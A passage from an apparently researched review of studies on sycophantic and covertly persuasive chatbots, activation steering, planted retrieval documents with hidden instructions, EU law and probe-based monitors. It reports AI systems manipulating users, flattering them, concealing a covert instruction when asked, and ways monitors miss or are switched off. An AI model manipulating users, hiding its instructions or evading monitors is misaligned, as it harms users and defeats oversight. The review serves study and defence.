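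Approval was also a poor predictor of what the conversations achieved. With every version, people changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails they had drafted. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between versions.

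Both papers suggest a problem for any company that chooses a steering strength by user ratings. Users could give higher ratings to the setting that agrees with them most, or at least not mark it down.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Stated trust is more informative when researchers know which answers are wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an attacker who can change a model's explanation but not its answer. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in their kind of reasoning (such as an analogy or a series of steps), evidence (such as citations and statistics), tone (neutral, flattering or emotional) and layout (plain text or visual emphasis).

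After each question, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 and picked the main reason for their rating:

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 20% to 25% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Their general view of AI | 11% to 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.4 | 4.8 |

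The paper's main claim is that people trust right and wrong answers almost equally. The 0.06-point gap between 4.53 and 4.59 supports this, but only for ratings that people based on the explanation. People chose the reason for their rating after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised an error would presumably choose "own knowledge" and not be counted in that group. The group is therefore left with cases in which people had little besides the explanation to judge by.

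People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well. Across all ratings, the gap between the two was 0.37 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This may be slightly too large, because the right answers came more often from medicine, business and physical science, where people trusted wrong answers most. Giving the wrong answers the same mix of subjects as the right ones reduces the gap to about 0.27 points.

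People's ability to doubt wrong answers depended on the question. For easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. For hard questions, wrong answers scored 0.2 points higher than right ones. People also trusted wrong answers more in medicine (5.10, against 4.76 for right ones) and in business. They were good at doubting wrong answers about politics and history (3.71, against 5.00 for right ones). Convincing explanations seem to mislead readers most when readers can't check them.

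Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually beat a flattering or emotional one. So an attacker may gain more from making a model sound like an expert than from making it gush. The paper also ranks individual combinations of the four features, but this ranking is unreliable. With 126 possible combinations and about 7,500 ratings, a typical combination would have about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones. The standard error of the gap between them is then

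√(3.6 / 45 + 2.8 / 15) ≈ 0.5 points

where 3.6 and 2.8 are typical variances of the ratings. The combination in first place had a gap of 0.91 in favour of wrong answers. Among so many combinations, chance alone could easily produce one that large.

Flattery was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. The participants hadn't said anything to the model, so praise for their question or insight had nothing to refer to. The survey measured how much they trusted the explanation, not whether they would act on the answer.

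People may also trust longer explanations more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Acting on bad advice

A chatbot's warmth can affect whether people accept its answers, as well as the ratings they give. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six obscure questions, such as which animals other than primates were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each person used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

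People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. Some always checked and others never did, so access to a search engine didn't remove overreliance, and the people who most needed to check may have been the least likely to. People who consulted a second AI were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. However, people chose their own sources, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

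Sycophancy can have a large effect on users' performance without lowering their ratings of the chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine learning programs, one with a very sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Both chatbots received a list of the student's misconceptions. The more sycophantic one was told to validate them, while the other usually corrected them without instructions to do so.

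| | Less sycophantic | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 49% | 5% |
| Share of working time spent following unhelpful advice | 3% | 47% |

Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, even though one gave worse advice. Measuring only total reliance would have shown no difference between the chatbots.

The students' ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment didn't differ significantly either, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice the sycophancy. Several blamed the way they had asked their questions. But they felt they had improved the program more with the less sycophantic chatbot and said it gave them more alternative ideas. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the other ratings. The difference in performance may be larger than in ordinary use, because few chatbots have a list of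 the user's misconceptions to work from.

### Does experience correct the mistake?

People might learn to distrust a bad adviser over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In the earlier discussions, the model had been right every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion.

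| | Persuaded by the model that was always right | Persuaded by the model that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the model's record made a difference of 46 points. Without feedback, people were no better at resisting the model that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues treat the two figures in the bottom row as equal. People relied heavily on the models from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw errors, so feedback worked mostly by reducing trust.

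This fits the results of the study of explanations, where three-quarters of the answers were wrong and people apparently never learned which. Fan and colleagues estimate that trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over all 40 questions.

The questions in the persuasion experiments were unusually hard to judge. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, but reported 64% confidence. People would presumably notice more errors on topics they know. Even so, arguing for a wrong answer put a model at little disadvantage. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants already felt very confident about their own answer, and it didn't help at all when the model gave a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65% in the fourth experiment).

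Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in these conversations, whereas Fan and colleagues found that it usually did worse than a neutral tone. Compliments may work better when they respond to something the person has just said. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random in these conversations, so another possible explanation is that the model praised people who were already starting to agree.

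### Misleading people with true examples

A sycophantic model can also mislead people without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people would first guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by 2. After each of their three guesses, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule, and people rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct.

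If the chatbot picks sequences to match the guess, even a perfectly logical person will go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the true rule allows 100, including those 10. Someone who thinks the two rules equally likely now sees 8-10-12. If they assume that the chatbot picked it at random from the sequences the rule allows, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the narrow rule = 1 × (1/10) / (1/100) = 10 to 1

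and a second matching sequence raises the odds to 100 to 1. A chatbot that really picked at random would have had a 90% chance of producing a sequence such as 2-8-14, which rules out the narrow rule immediately.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this kind of help brings a group of such reasoners no closer to the truth on average. In the example, suppose half of them guess the narrow rule and half guess the true one, and each sees one sequence chosen to match their own guess. Those with the narrow guess now give it a probability of 91%. Of those with the true guess, nine in ten see a sequence that rules out the narrow rule, and one in ten see a sequence that fits both and so also move to 91%. The average belief in the narrow rule is

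½ × 91% + ½ × (0.1 × 91%) ≈ 50%

exactly where it began, although nearly everyone is now more certain.

The experiment had five versions of the chatbot. The paper gives the average change in confidence for four of them:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
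| No instructions, but told to praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | Not given |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Users discovered the true rule about as rarely with the chatbot that had no instructions as with the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Adding praise didn't make discovery any less common, which suggests that the problem was the choice of examples, not the compliments. Every example sequence satisfied the true rule, so a user who fact-checked the chatbot would have found no errors.

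Some of the comparisons are weak. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could be chance (p = 0.143). The gap between random sequences and no instructions is large (p < 0.001), but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences). The puzzle was abstract and had little at stake, and someone investigating a medical symptom could look for evidence elsewhere. But someone who relies on one chatbot for all their examples may never see one that would prove them wrong.

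## Who could use this against users, and what would it add to a plain instruction?

Many of the chatbots in the previous section misled people because they were following instructions in a system prompt. Anyone who can write a system prompt can produce the same behavior without editing the model's activations. Vector steering therefore adds to the danger only if it influences people more than an instruction does or is harder to resist or detect.

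### Who can steer a model

| Who | Access | Possible routes | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Weights, activations, training and system prompt | Vector steering, input steering and further training | The replies, and the system prompt if the developer publishes it |
| Company deploying someone else's model | System prompt and the documents the model retrieves | Input steering | The replies, but rarely the system prompt |
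| Host of a model with public weights | Weights, activations and all text going in and out | Vector steering, input steering and further training | The replies and the model's name |
| Author of a document the model reads | Their own text | Input steering, if the model retrieves the document | Perhaps a link to the document |
| User, by accident | Their own messages | Input steering | The conversation, but not its effect on the activations |

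Everyone in the table who can add a vector can also write a system prompt. Vector steering therefore gives developers and hosts a second way to influence users, but it doesn't give that power to anyone who lacked it.

Hosts are easy to overlook. A company might rent a well-known open model from a host and build an app on it. If the host added a steering vector, neither the company nor its customers would see it, and they would probably assume the model behaves as its published test results suggest.

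Someone who can only write documents for a model to retrieve has much less access, but misleading documents can have a large effect when someone also controls the system prompt. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers planted misleading sources for a model to retrieve and used the system prompt to make it reframe the evidence. People who relied on the model made the right decision up to 50 percentage points less often, and AI agents deciding on someone's behalf did so up to 28 points less often. The researchers combined the two manipulations, so these figures don't measure the effect of the planted sources alone.

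Users can steer a model by accident. Someone who confides in a chatbot may unknowingly cause the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured.

### What an instruction already achieves

We need to know how much a prompted model can influence people before we can judge what a steering vector would add. The studies in this section test how prompts change a model's replies and how those replies affect people, but none of them measured activations.

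In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with people at changing opinions on UK policies. They told the models to persuade by providing information. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further the AI moved them than the humans did.

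| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Using the tool didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

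The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

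Across the human groups and AI versions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how much they felt the other side had lied or made things up. This form of misplaced trust doesn't depend on the model being warm or flattering.

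Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, and they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

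The persuaders in those experiments argued openly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested hidden goals instead. They gave 233 people hypothetical choices about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and assigned them one of three assistants. One assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. The third had a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. The table gives the share of decisions that switched to a harmful option:

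| Choices about | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful assistant, which would still leave a large gap.)

The tactics made no visible difference, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Each group contained about 38 people who made three decisions each. Even if those 114 decisions were independent, the difference between the two manipulative assistants on money has a standard error of

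√(0.61 × 0.39 / 114 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 114) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

so a true difference of 10 points could easily go undetected. The tactics did apparently make the assistant more suspicious. In the conversations about money, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant used tactics, compared with 13% when it had only a hidden goal.

People follow bad advice even when it costs them money, not only in hypothetical choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. Participants earned more if they chose well, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of best choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Saying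 the chatbot came from a bank, and disclosing the bank's interest, didn't weaken its influence. Paid human advisers had a significantly smaller effect.

How explicitly someone instructs the model makes a big difference. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had US voters discuss a policy with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations in which it had no such instruction. Without the instruction, they found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter. The average shift over all conversations was 3.5 points, and the instructed conversations account for it. (The paper calls these conversations "steered", but the researchers used prompts, not vectors.)

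Pradhan and colleagues found that models often push their own views without being asked. The result for uninstructed conversations suggests this may not persuade voters much, although the two studies used different questions and models.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave people a topic to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with features similar to ChatGPT's, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

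For the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against the first group's views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It had a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two for or against the policy in conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of the policy.

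| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

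The covert effect was so small because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income and because its remarks had little influence. Even after Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more chances, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Before those changes, only a third had encountered it in five weeks.

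If the instruction affected only the people who received one of these arguments, then

average effect = share reached × effect on those reached

With the instruction, the share of people reached rose 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of two in the difference between covert and open persuasion, and something else explains the remaining factor of five.

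Brevity is one likely reason, since the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the effect of the open chat immediately. They estimate an effect of 0.14 standard deviations on people reached through an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, though that comparison isn't properly randomised. More exposure didn't seem to help, as the third of the group with the most expected openings received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but changed their views no more.

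Even this mild attempt had a downside for the chatbot's owner. People in the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did, but they rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues argue that laboratory experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun, but few such conversations happen in ordinary use. They cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of this argument and note that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get from people outside a paid study.

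The field experiment may understate how persuasive an assistant could be. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the model to persuade, although other research has found that such training can make models more persuasive. People had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand and knew that they might encounter persuasive information. Even an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

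The experiment also concerns an assistant that has to bring up a topic itself, but a user who asks which fund to buy has already raised the topic. In Velez and colleagues' data, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, while the 2026 midterm elections made up about 0.7%. A company that wanted to sell something would therefore have many more chances to persuade users than one that wanted to change votes. For such a company, the almost 30-point effect on investment choices is probably more relevant than the 1-point effect on basic income.

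People who remain worried mostly point to future systems. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) concedes that laboratory results have mostly not affected the real world so far, and notes that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work, while software engineering has adopted it very quickly. But Linch expects AI to overtake the best human persuaders, perhaps soon. Linch's definition of persuasion includes long relationships, emotional appeals and changing what people think others believe, as well as argument.

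Gausen disagrees that this is mainly a future risk and cites experiments with nearly 100,000 participants. Much of that evidence comes from conversations that researchers arranged, so the objection about rare openings also applies to it. The objection applies less to Kirk and colleagues' trials of relationship-seeking, because a warm manner affects every conversation.

The field experiment is the better guide to covert political persuasion by current chatbots, because it also measures how often persuasion reaches people. It is much less reassuring about advice people ask for, or about a chatbot people have talked to every day for a year.

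### What a vector would add

Vector steering has not yet been shown to persuade people better than a plain instruction, and the vectors that Chang and colleagues tested didn't reliably increase attempts to persuade. If people are persuaded by the number of factual claims, a warmth vector changes the wrong thing, and an instruction to provide lots of information is hard to improve on. Steering may even make text less persuasive, since Adarsh and colleagues often found less evidence in steered text.

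A vector does give finer control than a prompt. Kirk and colleagues could set a model's warmth more precisely with one, so a company could try several strengths on different users and keep the one that brings most users back. The first draft of Velez and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, led the assistant to mention basic income four times as often when arguing for it as when arguing against it. They narrowed the gap in tests with software that rewrites prompts automatically, but participants still averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning the policy under one version and 1.8 under the other. It isn't clear that a vector would have done better, because steering a model equally strongly in opposite directions needn't change its replies equally.

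Some steering vectors, including the one Kirk and colleagues used, are harder for users to override than a prompt. This matters only when users suspect something and ask the model to change its behavior.

A model can refuse an instruction, but a steering vector works without its cooperation. This advantage is small at present because models often comply with instructions. In simulated conversations that gave an opening to bring up basic income, DeepSeek V3.2 argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 53 of 60. DeepSeek also kept the instruction secret when asked. If developers trained models to refuse covert persuasion, a vector would become more useful to a host who still wanted to persuade users covertly. Zhu and Zhu found that steering already controls refusals better than prompting does.

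The most important thing steering would add to a plain instruction is probably secrecy. An employee can leak a system prompt, a court can demand it, and anyone who sees it can understand it. A steering vector also leaves evidence, since the company has to store it and run code that adds it to the model's activations, but an inspector would need to test it to find out what it does.

However, neither method can hide its effect on the replies. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. Suppose an auditor samples ordinary conversations in which the topic comes up 3.4% of the time. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

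1 − (1 − 0.034)ⁿ

which reaches 95% after 87 conversations. If the auditor already suspects the topic and supplies an opening, a model that takes 75% of openings would reveal itself within two conversations 94% of the time.

These figures assume that any mention is suspicious. A vector that makes replies slightly warmer or more certain doesn't introduce a topic that would reveal it, so an auditor would have to compare many replies with those of an unmodified model. The auditor can run an unmodified copy if the model's weights are public, but only the developer has such a copy of a private model. An audit could also miss steering that the company applies only to certain users.

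### How MITRE classifies these attacks

The American non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public list of attacks on AI systems. One entry, "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation", covers attackers who use prompts to make a model's response look trustworthy. They might have the model adapt its language, or change the links, recommended next steps or details of retrieved documents that it shows.

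A more specific entry covers citations: an attacker can make a model give the wrong citation, invent one, or correctly cite a source that the attacker supplied. Readers would not catch the last of these by checking that the source exists. Fan and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in nearly every subject, so citations are a sensible target.

Another entry describes an attacker who writes documents so that a model will retrieve them and influence its user. MITRE says this exploits the user's trust in the system. The attacker might hide instructions for the model in tiny text or in text the same colour as the background, so even a user who opened the document wouldn't see them.

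MITRE rates all of these techniques "demonstrated", one step below "realized", its rating for techniques attackers have used in real incidents. The matching entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, doesn't list any defences yet.

The entry on trusted output covers only some of the actors in the table. It describes an adversary who operates in a victim's environment and wants to avoid detection by the system's users. That fits someone who plants a document, but not a company that steers its own chatbot against its customers, because the company already controls the system. The entry also describes manipulation through prompts rather than steering vectors.

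### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act does apply to companies that manipulate their own users. Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Guidance from Germany's regulator, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. With the details from the Act itself, they are:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
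2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions apply whether the technique is a prompt or a vector. Developers, hosts and companies that deploy models can all meet the first condition. It is less clear that the author of a planted document can, since they don't market the system and arguably don't use it.

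The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even when a company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, which fits the words "or effect" in the third condition. A company that chose a steering strength because users rated it highly couldn't defend itself merely by saying that it never meant to mislead them. It could still argue that its technique wasn't "purposefully manipulative".

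The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They were adopted on 4 February 2025 and are not binding, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The version listed as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated 29 July 2025. A later amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, and these apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

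The condition about significant harm probably excludes much of what the experiments measured. A hidden instruction to argue against someone's politics looks deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that a 1-point shift in opinion on basic income caused significant harm. Kirk and colleagues' warm model claimed experiences it never had, yet a month of using it had no detectable effect on people's emotional health. The strongest case would be a chatbot that led customers to put their savings into a worse fund, because both the distorted decision and the loss are measurable.

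To establish a breach, the regulator would therefore need evidence of how the replies affected users, or were likely to affect them, even if it had found a manipulative vector on a company's servers.

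## Can monitors detect the shift inside the model?

A reader may not notice that a steered model's replies are slightly warmer or more certain than usual. The change can be much clearer in the projection of the model's activations onto the steered direction. A monitor is a program that computes such projections, or a probe's output, while the model runs and raises an alarm when the result is unusual. Researchers have mostly tested monitors on models' activations and replies. In this section, only the study of an interface called DISARM also measured what people came to believe.

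### How a monitor works

A company that wants to know when its chatbot is manipulating someone first has to choose what to measure. A warmth direction is easy to build, but most warm replies are harmless. A probe trained on manipulative and honest replies measures manipulation more directly, though someone has to label the examples. Beaglehole and colleagues trained probes for other concepts with as few as 64 labelled prompts. They fitted a predictor to each layer's activations, then trained a final predictor to combine the layers.

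Next, the company establishes the normal range by running the model on ordinary conversations and recording the average and standard deviation of the projection at a fixed layer. Different kinds of conversation need different ranges, because models drift along the Assistant Axis in therapy-like conversations even without an attack.

The monitor then takes a reading at the last token before the reply and at every token of the reply. The first reading shows what the input has done to the model before the user sees anything. To compare a reading with the normal range, the monitor computes

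z = (p − normal average) / normal standard deviation

If the projection normally averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (invented numbers), a projection of 2.4 gives z = 4, which is very unusual. The choice of layer matters because a monitor at layer 15 would miss a vector added at layer 20, except for indirect effects once the steered words are part of the context.

Averaging a monitor's readings over a long reply can hide a short manipulative passage. If 10 consecutive tokens each have a reading of 8 and the other 990 have a reading of 1, the average is only 1.07. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had this problem with long inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. One of their solutions was to average over every stretch of 10 tokens and keep the highest average, which would be 8 here.

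Finally, the company sets a threshold and decides what happens when an alarm goes off. The program could log the conversation, have another model check it, hold back the reply or warn the user. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two thresholds. Their system uses the probe's result when the score is below the lower threshold or above the higher one, and uses a language model when the score is in between. The system used Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time and had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

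Those probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not manipulation of users, and they examine only the input. They also didn't stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

### Who can run one

Like vector steering, this kind of monitor requires access to the running model, so only the developer or host can run one. Anyone else, including a regulator, needs their cooperation.

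A monitor can help an honest company find planted documents that change its model's behaviour, or conversations in which the model drifts by accident. It offers users little protection from a dishonest company, which can switch it off or set the threshold so high that it never raises an alarm.

Outsiders who cannot read a closed model's activations have a partial substitute. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes replaying transcripts of Gemini through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and applying probes to the open model's activations. One probe was good at recognising transcripts in which an AI agent had falsified something. But the open model processes only the transcript, so this method can detect a steering vector in the original model only if the vector changed the text.

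### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that 1,000 of a company's million conversations are manipulative, and that its probe catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the honest ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| No alarm | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

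Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are right, or about 8%. The general formula, which Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, apply to monitors that read text, is

share of alarms that are right = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

where c is the share of manipulative conversations the monitor catches, f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of all conversations that are manipulative.

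Catching more of the manipulative conversations would barely make the probe's flags more reliable. Even if it caught all 1,000, only 9% of the conversations it flagged would be manipulative. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 47%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. A reviewer who reads only flagged conversations would find manipulation about 80 times as often as one who reads conversations at random. But if users saw a warning after every alarm, about 11 out of 12 warnings would be wrong.

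A second check can help. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 810 true and about 500 false alarms remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms are true. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If an affectionate tone triggers both by mistake, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

The arithmetic gets worse if the 1% applies to each reply rather than each conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false-alarm rate per reading becomes

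1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

over ten independent readings. In the example, a 1% rate per reply would produce a false alarm in 18% of honest conversations with 20 replies, or about 180,000 conversations if they were all that long. Readings from the same conversation tend to be alike, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the company has to measure it per conversation to find out.

Very low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to establish. Suppose the company sets the threshold at the highest score among m honest conversations. If more than a share f of honest conversations really score above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did is less than (1 − f)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most f, the company needs

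m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

This comes to 59 conversations for a rate of 5%, but almost 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The conversations must also be independent and resemble the ones the monitor will later check.

### How well probes do at low false-alarm rates

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks manipulative conversations above honest ones overall, so it can be misleading when only a few false alarms are acceptable. Suppose 98 out of 100 honest conversations score below every manipulative one, and the other two score above every manipulative one. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows at most one false alarm misses all the manipulative conversations.

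Something similar happens with real probes. The one for falsification in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. Gao found gaps like this on three tasks, after choosing thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5% or 10%:

| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | Caught, 5% target | Caught, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
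| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Requests the model would refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent about to obey planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |

The monitors in the first two rows combined activations with text. On the third task, two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%, though their thresholds were meant to give 10%. Gao attributes this to differences between the cases used to set the thresholds and the test cases. The test set had only 75 cases for measuring false alarms and 38 for measuring detection, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

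Even so, activations can reveal more than text does. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the text, with both set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. On each AI agent, the best probe flagged more of the steps after misconduct began. On one large Qwen model, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. Beaglehole and colleagues also compared their probes with GPT-4o. On one test of detecting made-up answers, probes on a small Llama model were right 94% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. On another, the scores were 68% and 67%. The probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples from each test, while GPT-4o had only instructions.

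None of these probes was built to detect a chatbot manipulating its user. A probe for falsehoods seems the closest match, but it would presumably miss a chatbot that misleads people with carefully chosen true examples. Persuasion probes exist, but the one Jaipersaud and colleagues built responded partly to friendliness. Hewitt's counterexamples are another reason for caution, because a direction that tracks warmth at ordinary strengths may track something else at unusual ones.

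### Can a model notice a vector in itself?

A developer could ask the model itself whether someone has altered its activations. Macar and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They told Gemma 3 27B that they might inject a "thought", added a vector for a concept such as bread, and asked whether the model detected anything. Its answer was yes in 10.8% of trials at a steering strength of 2, and in none of the trials without a vector.

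The model may have more information than its answers suggest. When Macar and colleagues deleted the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. They think models learn during training to deny having thoughts. Similarly, *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not a vector had been added, but that other prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84%.

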